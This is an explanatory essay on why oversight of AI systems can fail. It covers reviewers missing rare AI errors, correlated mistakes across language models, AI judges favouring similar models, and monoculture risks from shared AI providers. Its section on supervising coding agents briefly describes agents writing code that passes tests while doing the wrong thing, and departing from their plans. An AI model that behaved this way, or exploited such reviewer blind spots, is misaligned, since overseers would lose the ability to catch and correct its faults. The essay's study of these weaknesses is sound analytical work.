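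People don't always trust a machine more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision when a wrong first reading came from an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0% with a person) because the AI raised more false alarms.

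Two other hopeful results count only the errors that people noticed. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76 of them, but this doesn't show how many of its errors they accepted. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists working with an AI made fewer errors overall. They reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, but that figure excludes any they missed.

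AI can improve people's average performance and still make them worse on the cases it gets wrong. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after the Nottingham team published the NHS study in *Radiology*, the journal published another study showing that AI helped general radiologists find more cancers. Similarly, the students in Skitka's simulator did better overall with the aid but much worse when it was wrong.

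### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a good deployed system would be. Frequent errors might put people on guard, so the results could understate the share of errors they miss in practice. One reason to expect this is the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that misses rise as disease becomes less common. He said that about 0.4% of a North American breast screening population has disease; half of the mammograms in Pesapane's study showed cancer.

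*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people labelling data. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of cases. Pooling more people's judgements didn't help in that condition. If three independent checkers each miss 60% of defects, a majority vote misses 65%. Letting any one of them raise the alarm would reduce this to 22% but cause more false alarms.

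Part of the effect is a sensible response to the odds. In signal detection theory, each case gives the checker an impression of how suspicious it looks. Suppose these impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for sound cases and on d for defective ones. A checker who wants to minimise the total cost of mistakes will then have

miss rate = Φ( ln(β)/d − d/2 ), where β = ((1 − q)/q) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

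Here q is the share of cases that are defective, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. If d is 2 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the checker misses 16% of defects when half of all cases are defective, 54% when 10% are, and 90% when 1% are. The checker is equally good at telling sound from defective cases at all three rates, but needs stronger evidence to flag a defect when defects are rarer.

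If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best miss rate at 1% prevalence falls back to 16%, but the checker would also flag 16% of the sound cases. An employer who wants few misses therefore has to tolerate many false alarms. People may also stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything, which would raise the miss rate further.

### When a better AI makes up for a worse reviewer

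Fewer errors may get through as AI improves, even if better AI weakens oversight, as the World Economic Forum article warns. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while its reviewer's miss rate rises from 20% to 60%. In 1,000 cases, the old AI would make 100 errors and the reviewer would miss 20. The new AI would make ten and the reviewer would miss six. This is safer, even though the reviewer would catch only four errors instead of 80. If the reviewer caught nothing, ten errors would get through, which is still fewer than 20.

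This calculation treats every error as equally harmful. Suppose 10 of the original 100 errors were serious and 90 were minor, and the upgrade removed only the minor ones. Before the upgrade, two serious and 18 minor errors went unnoticed. Afterwards, six serious errors went unnoticed. The upgrade increases total harm if a serious error does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a minor one, and in medicine it could easily do 50 times as much.

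The gain can also disappear if the better AI leads an employer to process more cases. If the number of cases grows more than about 3.3 times, more errors will go unnoticed in total than before, although some of the extra cases may bring benefits. A faulty update could also eliminate the gain. If it raised the AI's error rate to 5% and the reviewer kept missing 60% of errors, 30 errors would go unnoticed per 1,000 cases.

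### Supervising coding agents

Code reviewers face this problem when an agent writes code that runs and passes its tests but does the wrong thing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing such defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. For example, if an agent writes a function that rounds every payment down, a reviewer won't find the fault by rerunning tests that don't check rounding, but will find it by trying a payment that should be rounded up.

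In the interviews with experienced developers that Mitchell and colleagues cite, some developers also treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Reading a plan is much quicker than reading all the code, and it can reveal a bad approach early. But an agent can depart from its plan, or carry out a good plan badly.

These shortcuts matter because many companies depend on human checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate them. It is hard to tell from an AI's accuracy how much checking it needs. In another study the paper cites, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

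The evidence for approval fatigue is weaker than the number of complaints about it might suggest. These interviews and experiments don't establish how often developers approve agents' requests in ordinary work or how long they spend on each change. Approval rates would also be hard to interpret. If an agent makes 200 requests and one is harmful, a perfect overseer approves 99.5% and someone who approves everything approves 100%. Review time is a little more useful, because nobody can read a 300-line change in ten seconds, but a developer who spends ten minutes on it may still run the wrong checks. The relevant measure is the share of harmful requests or defective changes that people approve.

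### Measuring vigilance in ordinary work

A convincing test would plant realistic AI errors in professionals' normal work for a year or more, with someone else ready to catch any they missed. It would randomly assign participants to see either frequent or rare errors. A comparison group would do the same work without AI and look for the same defects. The researchers would track monthly miss rates, separating wrong advice from missing warnings and serious errors from minor ones.

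Such a study would be slow because it tests whether people notice rare errors, so the planted errors must stay rare. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 40% would take about 80 errors per group, even if every result were independent. At one error per 100 cases, that is 8,000 cases per group, preferably spread over many people. Employers could instead have independent experts recheck a random sample of approved work. This requires no planted errors, but if six errors escape per 1,000 cases, the experts would have to recheck nearly 17,000 cases to find 100 errors.

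If professionals using AI continued to miss errors about as often as colleagues working without it, even when the errors were rare and serious, the case for relying on human overseers would be much stronger. If they missed steadily more errors over the year, employers would need either an AI accurate enough to make up for the missed errors or another check that didn't depend on the same person's attention.

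## Whether different AI systems make the same mistakes

A second AI model, preferably from another company, can provide a check that doesn't depend on a tired person's attention. One model might write code while another reviews it, or two classifiers might read the same mammogram. How much this helps depends on how much the two models' misses overlap, which is r in the formula for what gets past two checkers.

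### Measuring shared errors

We can't measure the overlap by counting how often two models agree, because accurate models mostly agree by being right. Error consistency, a measure from 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this. It treats two models as agreeing on a case if both are right or both are wrong:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

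Expected agreement is how often two models would agree if their errors were independent. If each is 90% accurate, both would be right on 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, their error consistency is the excess agreement divided by the largest possible excess, which is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A score of 0 means no overlap beyond chance, and 1 means the models err on exactly the same cases.

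An error consistency score of 0.44 removes much of the benefit of a second model. The two models are each wrong on 10% of cases, and they disagree on 10%. Since they are equally accurate, each is the only one wrong on 5% of cases, and both are wrong on another 5%. The second model therefore misses half of the first one's errors, instead of the tenth it would miss if their errors were independent. When two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals r.

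Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out two weaknesses in this measure. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement. If one model diagnoses leukaemia and another a nerve disorder in a patient who has scurvy, both are wrong, but their disagreement would at least warn the doctor. The measure also ignores how confident the models are. On a yes-or-no question, a model that puts 51% on "yes" and one that puts 49% on it count as giving different answers, although their probabilities are almost identical.

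Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses the same formula but redefines both terms. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement assumes that each model's probability of choosing the right answer is always its average, and that the remaining probability is split evenly among the wrong options.

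Suppose the two 90% accurate models answer questions with four options and are always certain of their answers. Their expected agreement is 81% plus a third of 1%, or 81.3%. Their CAPA is about 0.46 if they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and about 0.20 if they never do. Their error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

The more useful measure depends on how the employer uses the second model. If that model only approves or rejects the first model's work, the employer needs to know how often both fail. If the two models answer separately and a person looks into every disagreement, only identical wrong answers get through.

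### What the 2025 studies found

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards, which record how each model answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
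|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The rate of agreement expected by chance is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Nearly every pair of models exceeded that rate. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. These percentages are calculated only from questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both fail and can't replace r.

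Models from the same developer shared more wrong answers than models from different developers, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. A shared architecture added nearly 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also had more wrong answers in common, even across developers and architectures, which is a concern for anyone hoping to make a system safer by combining the best models. But Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. A weak model may pick any of three wrong options, while two strong models both avoid the implausible ones and pick the same plausible one.

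The same study also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions. In a hiring simulation, each firm picked one of the models at random, used its ratings to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked its interviewees independently at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none.

The 0.3% figure is a harsh standard because it assumes that firms choose at random, ignoring the résumés. Twenty careful human recruiters would also agree that some applicants don't suit the job. If 20 firms ranked applicants identically, they would all reject the same 75%. Kim and colleagues also simulated a market in which each firm filled one job and applicants could choose between offers. When every firm used the same model, applicants who found jobs got ones they preferred on average, because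 those with offers had more to choose from. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, although these made more similar choices than models picked at random. The effects of shared AI across an industry therefore depend on more than the number of shared rejections.

### When one model grades another

An AI judge is a model that grades the answers of other models. Goel and colleagues had nine judges, working without an answer key, grade 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own. The average correlation between the marks and CAPA, a measure of this resemblance, was 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models give answers similar to those of accurate judges. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

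A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen).

A model that judges other models' answers can favour related models without recognising them. As Kim and colleagues explain, if the judge would give the same wrong answer as the other model, it marks that answer as right. It also marks down correct answers to questions it would get wrong itself. In their data, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Barring a model from grading its own work is therefore not enough, because a model from another company may make the same errors.

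Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. If this trend continues, AI overseers will become less independent of the models they check, while people will rely on them more to find errors that are too hard for people to find themselves.

Both papers mainly tested models from 2024 or earlier. The judges came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, and the newest models in the hiring simulation included GPT-4o mini and a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024. These models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to the systems employers are now buying.

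### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

The error consistency of 0.44 in the worked example could come entirely from some questions being harder than others, rather than from any similarity between the two models. Suppose both models always answer 80% of the questions correctly, and each independently has a 50% chance of being right on each of the other 20%. Each model is then 90% accurate overall, and both are wrong on a quarter of the hard questions, or 5% of all questions. This gives an error consistency of 0.44.

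*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) makes this criticism of both 2025 studies. Nikhil Garg also worked on the Kim study. The paper uses item response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate how hard each question is and how able each model is, then checks for agreement that these estimates don't explain. On the HELM data, accounting for question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations and made some slightly negative.

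However, the method estimates how hard each question is from the same models it is testing. If every model has the same weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlations between them became indistinguishable from noise. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when every model in the sample makes them. The researchers also proved that any pattern of agreement is consistent with independence if independence is defined flexibly enough.

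Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the HELM models were independent or too alike for the method to work. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than their strengths in subjects such as maths or reading, so the researchers conclude that some real monoculture remains.

The criticism matters more for choosing a remedy than for predicting how many errors get through. If two models miss the same 5% of tumours, the harm to those patients is the same whatever the cause. If those tumours are hard for every model to detect, buying the second model from a different company won't help, and the hospital needs a better model or another kind of check. If the two models instead share a quirk of training, a model without that quirk could catch what they miss.

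Multiple-choice tests can also make models' errors overlap in ways that wouldn't occur in ordinary work, such as writing a radiology report, where there are no answer letters to choose from. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for shared patterns in the errors of 24 models. The largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. After corrections for this, only a marginal excess of shared structure remained.

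Mistakes in the answer key cause a similar problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, mentions one where the key lists B but every model answers D. If the key is wrong, the models only appear to share an error. Questions with faulty keys make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Two flawless models would lose marks only on these questions, so their errors would look perfectly correlated. This could account for part of the convergence among accurate models, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

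### Measurements on newer models

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested whether pairs of AI models fail the same questions more often than the questions' difficulty would predict. They tested 18 models and, for each pair, judged a question's difficulty by how many of the other 16 models failed it. They gave more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. Some models from different companies, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, shared errors more often than difficulty predicted, to a statistically significant degree.

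AI judges also tended to overrate models that shared their errors, with a correlation of about 0.5 on one set of questions and 0.45 on a set of maths problems. Kuai and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving less weight to judges that shared errors with each other or with the model they were grading. This raised a three-judge panel's accuracy from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%. But weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%, so information about shared errors added almost nothing in this case.

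*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) gives the best recent estimate of the size of the overlap. Tieman and Markou had 38 models, including GPT-5.6, answer every question in ten sets five times. In cases where at least one of two models was wrong, they counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then subtracted the amount expected by chance, allowing for wrong options that most models tend to choose. They argue that CAPA is the wrong measure for redundancy because it also counts agreement on right answers.

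On this scale, 0 means that two models share errors no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that whenever either model fails, both fail with the same answer. The average was about 0.14, well above chance but far from complete overlap. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figures, so it can't show whether the overlap has grown. The chance correction uses each model's overall error rate, so the score probably still partly reflects some questions being hard for all models.

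The overlap varied widely between pairs of models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one pair gave the same wrong answer in 46.5% of the cases where either model was wrong, and another pair in only 2.1%, before correcting for chance. Tieman and Markou found that they could partly predict such differences from how the models write. They took responses to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, using software like that used to shrink computer files. Two texts that follow similar patterns compress better together than separately. The fifth of pairs with the least similar patterns scored 0.086 on shared errors, compared with 0.167 for the most similar fifth. Similarity in meaning barely predicted shared errors.

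An employer could run this test without knowing any correct answers, which makes it an attractive way to choose a second model. However, the relationship is modest, and Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether systems with models chosen this way make fewer mistakes.

Some newer evidence conflicts with the idea that better models are more alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports how far several models' responses deviated from what was wanted on 62 tasks. The two best models, Claude and Gemini, had nearly unrelated patterns of deviation (a correlation of 0.12), while the average correlation among the weaker models was 0.90. One pair can't overturn a trend across 130 models, but it suggests that two leading models can differ enough to be useful checks on each other.

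### Forecasting errors and the people who ask AI

Predicting future events avoids the problems with answer letters and faulty keys, and people already ask AI for predictions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated markets in which AI agents bet on 50 questions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that a group is worth:

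effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents with the correlation found between different models would be equivalent to about 2.2. Mixing models therefore helps, but ten agents still fall far short of ten independent forecasters. The market with ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent (70.2%).

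Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

This comparison probably exaggerates the flaws the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 30% chance will make the same large error if it happens, because neither could have known. Still, all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is unlikely to be luck.

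Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd moved towards the models' predictions, but it also moved towards the true answer, as the models' forecasts tended to do. Once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining influence of AI was small enough to be due to chance.

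This result is weak evidence that people resist AI's errors. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. ChatGPT had been available for only about two months by the start of February 2023, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled. The models Spiro used to represent AI's opinion came out later, so the forecasters could not have consulted them.

Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training text, rather than people picking up the models' biases. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's overestimates across five subjects, such as technology and health, had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with only five subjects, the change could easily be chance. If Spiro is right, an AI asked for a second opinion may confidently repeat the person's own mistake.

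### Why models might converge

Shared training data is the most obvious reason different AI systems make the same mistakes. Developers draw on much of the same internet text, so a common misconception or a gap in that text can affect all their models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically why training more models on the same data may not fix this. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but good qualifications, and the training data covers 1,000 people chosen at random. There is a 37% chance that the data includes nobody from the group. If so, 20 models trained on it may all reject a qualified member of the group, because the data contains no evidence that such people do well. With five times as much data, the chance of leaving out the group falls below 1%.

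Other errors come from random choices during training, such as a model's starting values. If these choices cause a model to fail on a particular case 20% of the time, three separately trained models will all fail on it only 0.8% of the time, even with the same data. Using extra models therefore protects well against these random errors, but does little about errors caused by gaps in the data.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on the stronger model's faults. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that groups of models distilled from the same teacher model shared more weaknesses than the models they started from. As a result, products from different companies could be much more alike than a buyer would guess, especially if neither company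 discloses which model's outputs it trained on.

Developers also train models to give answers that people rate highly. The title *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture* identifies this step as a cause of similarity between models, and Goel and colleagues found that errors converged more strongly among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

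None of this evidence shows how much each cause contributes. Models from one company share data, architecture and training methods, so comparing finished models can't separate the effects of each. Kuai and colleagues say their method detects dependence between models but doesn't identify its source.

### What would settle the matter

Neither Kim's study nor Goel's measured how often two human experts make the same mistakes on the same questions, and this is the most useful comparison still missing. A better study would give the same real cases to several current AI models and several professionals, then measure how often two AIs, two people, or an AI and a person make the same mistakes. The participants would write free-form answers, and independent experts would check the answer key, particularly where every model's answer differed from it.

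Such a study has to be large when the models rarely miss defects. If two models each miss 1% of defects independently, both would miss about 1 defect in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation (r) of 0.3, both would miss about 31. A test with 10,000 known defects could easily distinguish these cases. A test with 300 could not, since it would probably contain no joint misses if the models were independent and only about one if they were correlated.

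Researchers would also need to try several definitions of independence. Jo and colleagues advise choosing these on theoretical grounds and including a varied set of models and questions. If the result changes with the definition, researchers should look for the reason, as Jo and colleagues did when they compared the Hugging Face clusters with the models' origins.

Developers could investigate why models make similar mistakes by training sets of small models that differ in only one respect, such as their data, teacher model or preference training. This would show which change makes errors less alike, though the answer might differ for large models. The change must also preserve accuracy, which Goel and colleagues describe as a hard problem in itself. Spiro proposes testing whether people absorb AI's errors with a trial that randomly assigns forecasters to work with or without AI assistance.

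Leaderboards already record each model's answer to each question, so they could repeat the basic measurements of shared mistakes for every new generation of models. If two models from different developers shared no more mistakes than two radiologists do, a hospital could replace two radiologists with two equally accurate models without losing independence between the readings. If the models shared many mistakes with each other but few with people, the hospital would have a good reason to keep one human reader.

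## What happens when many firms depend on the same AI

Suppose ten investment funds each use an AI system to help decide what to sell, and each fund's system has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the systems are separate and fail independently, at least one fails on 9.6% of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and all ten practically never fail together. If the funds share one system, all ten fail together on 1% of days. Either way, there is an average of one fund failure every ten days.

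Sharing therefore does more harm only if losses grow faster than the number of firms hit, as they sometimes do. Suppose a failure makes a fund sell shares it should have kept, and the price falls in proportion to the number of funds selling. Ten funds selling together then each lose ten times as much as one selling alone, so the total loss is 100 times as large. If a fund that sells alone loses 1 unit, the averages are:

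| Arrangement | Days with any failure | Days when all ten fail | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate systems | 9.6% | practically none | 0.11 |
| Separate systems with one shared component | 8.7% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| One shared system | 1% | 1% | 1.00 |

In the middle row, a tenth of each fund's failures come from something all ten share, such as a cloud provider. That alone nearly doubles the average loss. For a fully shared system to do no more harm than ten separate ones, it would have to fail about one-ninth as often as they do. A specialist supplier might manage this, since it can afford more engineers than any of its customers.

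In other industries, losses grow more slowly than the number of firms affected. If most of the cost is in finding and fixing the fault, ten firms that share a system pay for one repair instead of ten.

### When a more accurate algorithm leaves firms worse off

A shared algorithm can also do harm without malfunctioning. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a simple model of hiring. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with a supplier's algorithm, which is more accurate. Recruiters at the two firms make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

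If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the second name on the same list. If it used its own recruiters instead, they would judge the candidates independently and might favour a good one whom the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. The committee can hire the top two candidates from one meeting, or hire the first and meet again the next day to rank the others afresh. In many plausible cases, meeting again gives a better second hire on average.

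For example, suppose three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Errors follow the Mallows model, a standard one in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
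|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use it and get 123.6 each, although they would have got 124.1 each with their own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's journey slower. They prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm will leave both firms worse off in this way if two conditions hold. A firm must gain from a fresh ranking, as in the committee example, and it must do better when the firm that hires before it ranks less accurately.

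The theorem shows that the trap exists, but not that it is common or causes large losses. In this example, the loss is less than 0.5%, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, both firms gain by sharing it, and if it is less accurate, a firm whose rival uses it would rather keep its own recruiters.

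*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a hiring market in which firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings. It derives a tight bound on the resulting loss and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. In a closely related model, firms are known to get at least half the value of the best possible outcome. They would usually get much more, but a guarantee of half would be too weak for a hospital.

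### A defence of monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Manish Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 model, so the paper partly reassesses his own warning.

Hedden and Raghavan reject the most common objection to a shared algorithm, which is that it shuts some people out of every job. If 90 firms hire one person each from 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. With separate algorithms, even someone whom every firm ranks second can be left out, because each firm may prefer a different person. Hedden and Raghavan also think an interview is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, so they would not be persuaded by the simulation in which about a fifth of applicants got no interview from any of 20 firms.

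Critics also worry that one biased algorithm could exclude a whole ethnic group, while 90 separate algorithms are unlikely to share the same bias. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate algorithms can exclude a group without putting it at the bottom of every list. If we know nothing about the algorithms, a group is as likely to be excluded by one shared algorithm as by separate ones. A shared algorithm is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, but separate algorithms are riskier if none is.

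They also reject the objection that a shared algorithm takes away people's power to improve their prospects, or makes the system too easy to game. A single algorithm gives applicants only one system to adapt to, but separate algorithms reward people who have the means to send out many applications, so there are arguments on both sides.

They partly accept that sharing an algorithm loses information. Ten independent opinions of a candidate contain more information than one, and a market can use it even if no firm sees all ten. In a model by Peng and Garg that they discuss, firms with independent algorithms come close to hiring only the best candidates as the number of firms grows, while firms that share an imperfect algorithm all repeat its mistakes. This result depends on extreme errors being rare and on errors being independent, which they often aren't among people or AI models.

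The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns learning. Suppose doctors must choose between two treatments and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment has an unlucky start and every doctor sees the same record, they may all abandon it and never discover their mistake. If separate groups of doctors keep their own records, one group may keep using the better treatment. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, a shared record is more likely than separate records to leave society wrong about which option is best. Even a few people who ignore the recommendation can reduce this problem, and large online platforms deliberately try some options that they rate lower.

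One proposed remedy is for every firm to use the same ensemble, which combines several algorithms into one. In a simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble made the best hires, firms with separate algorithms came close behind, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worse. In a second simulation, the same 100 candidates were up for hire in each of 200 rounds. The ensemble again led to the best hires, and society learned roughly as much about the candidates as it did with separate algorithms.

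The ensemble does well because averaging cancels out independent errors. In the first simulation, each algorithm's errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, so averaging ten algorithms reduces it to about 0.16. If the errors had a correlation of 0.4, like those of different models in the simulated betting markets, averaging would reduce it only to about 0.34, and much of the benefit would disappear. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that firms could build an ensemble from human judgement, because firms would have to ask every hiring manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

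This defence works less well for safety than for hiring. It relies on the number of jobs being fixed, so that rejecting one applicant gives another a chance. The number of missed tumours isn't fixed, so if every hospital uses a classifier that overlooks one kind of tumour, the patients who have it are harmed without anyone else benefiting. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine to future work. An ensemble can correct some wrong judgements, but it is still a single system, so every firm loses it at once if it stops working.

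### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, three of the best-known AI services, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, were disrupted at the same time for 93 minutes. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records. Anthropic reported faults with Claude and SpaceXAI with Grok shortly after 9:25 a.m. US Eastern time, and OpenAI reported one with ChatGPT at 10:43. All three services had recovered by 1:07 p.m. The failures also affected the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. Some people had problems with Gemini, though Google had not confirmed a widespread outage.

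OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed its infrastructure. SpaceXAI said its Memphis computing centre had gone down and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which suggests that other organisations depend on that centre. A centre like this could be a hidden shared component. However, no company linked the three incidents, and Ticong notes that the timing alone doesn't establish a common cause.

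It is hard to say how surprising the overlap was. If each service were down 2% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be down together for about four minutes a year on average. If each were down 5% of the time, it would be just over an hour. Outages may cluster during working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, so even services with nothing in common could fail together more often than if their outages were independent.

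A second supplier helps only if a firm can switch to it quickly. Ticong suggests testing this by temporarily removing the main model and checking whether employees can finish the same task without new permissions or help from engineers. The other fallback is for people to do the work themselves, which is possible only if they still know how.

### What financial authorities have found and what they fear

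Finance has some of the best data on dependence, because regulators can ask firms which systems they use. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports a survey by two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Among the AI systems that matter most to the firms, the share from outside suppliers rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. Across all AI systems, it rose from 17% in 2022 to 39%.

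These figures measure outsourcing, which need not be concentrated among a few suppliers. If 20 suppliers shared the 53% equally, one supplier's failure would affect fewer than 3% of the important systems. If one supplier had three-quarters of the 53%, its failure would affect about 40% of them.

The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found in 13 workshops about banks' AI that most of the banks in the sample had built their own models for credit decisions and fraud detection, but tended to run them on cloud providers' computers. These banks may therefore make fairly independent judgements but still be exposed to the same outages.

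EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider, and that malicious attacks made up a relatively small share of major incidents. These figures cover technology suppliers in general, so they don't show how many incidents involved AI.

Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). But ECB president Christine Lagarde said most current uses involve limited autonomy. A bank that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings counts as a user, but it would cope with an outage more easily than one whose chatbot approves loans.

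The concerns go beyond these findings. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature for the ECB's November 2026 stability review, examines the risks of banks relying on a few model and cloud providers. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), this reliance could expose banks to the same risks even when they use AI for different tasks. A bank could also be exposed indirectly, through business customers that depend on those providers. The feature calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

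In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić writes that heavy reliance on a few providers already adds to operational risk. In a June 2026 letter to a member of the European Parliament, the ECB wrote more tentatively that AI risks "could become systemic" if widely used tools failed at many firms at once. Regulators also worry that similar models will react to news in the same way, which could produce the simultaneous selling in the ten-fund example. These warnings are plausible, but none describes a financial crisis that shared AI has caused.

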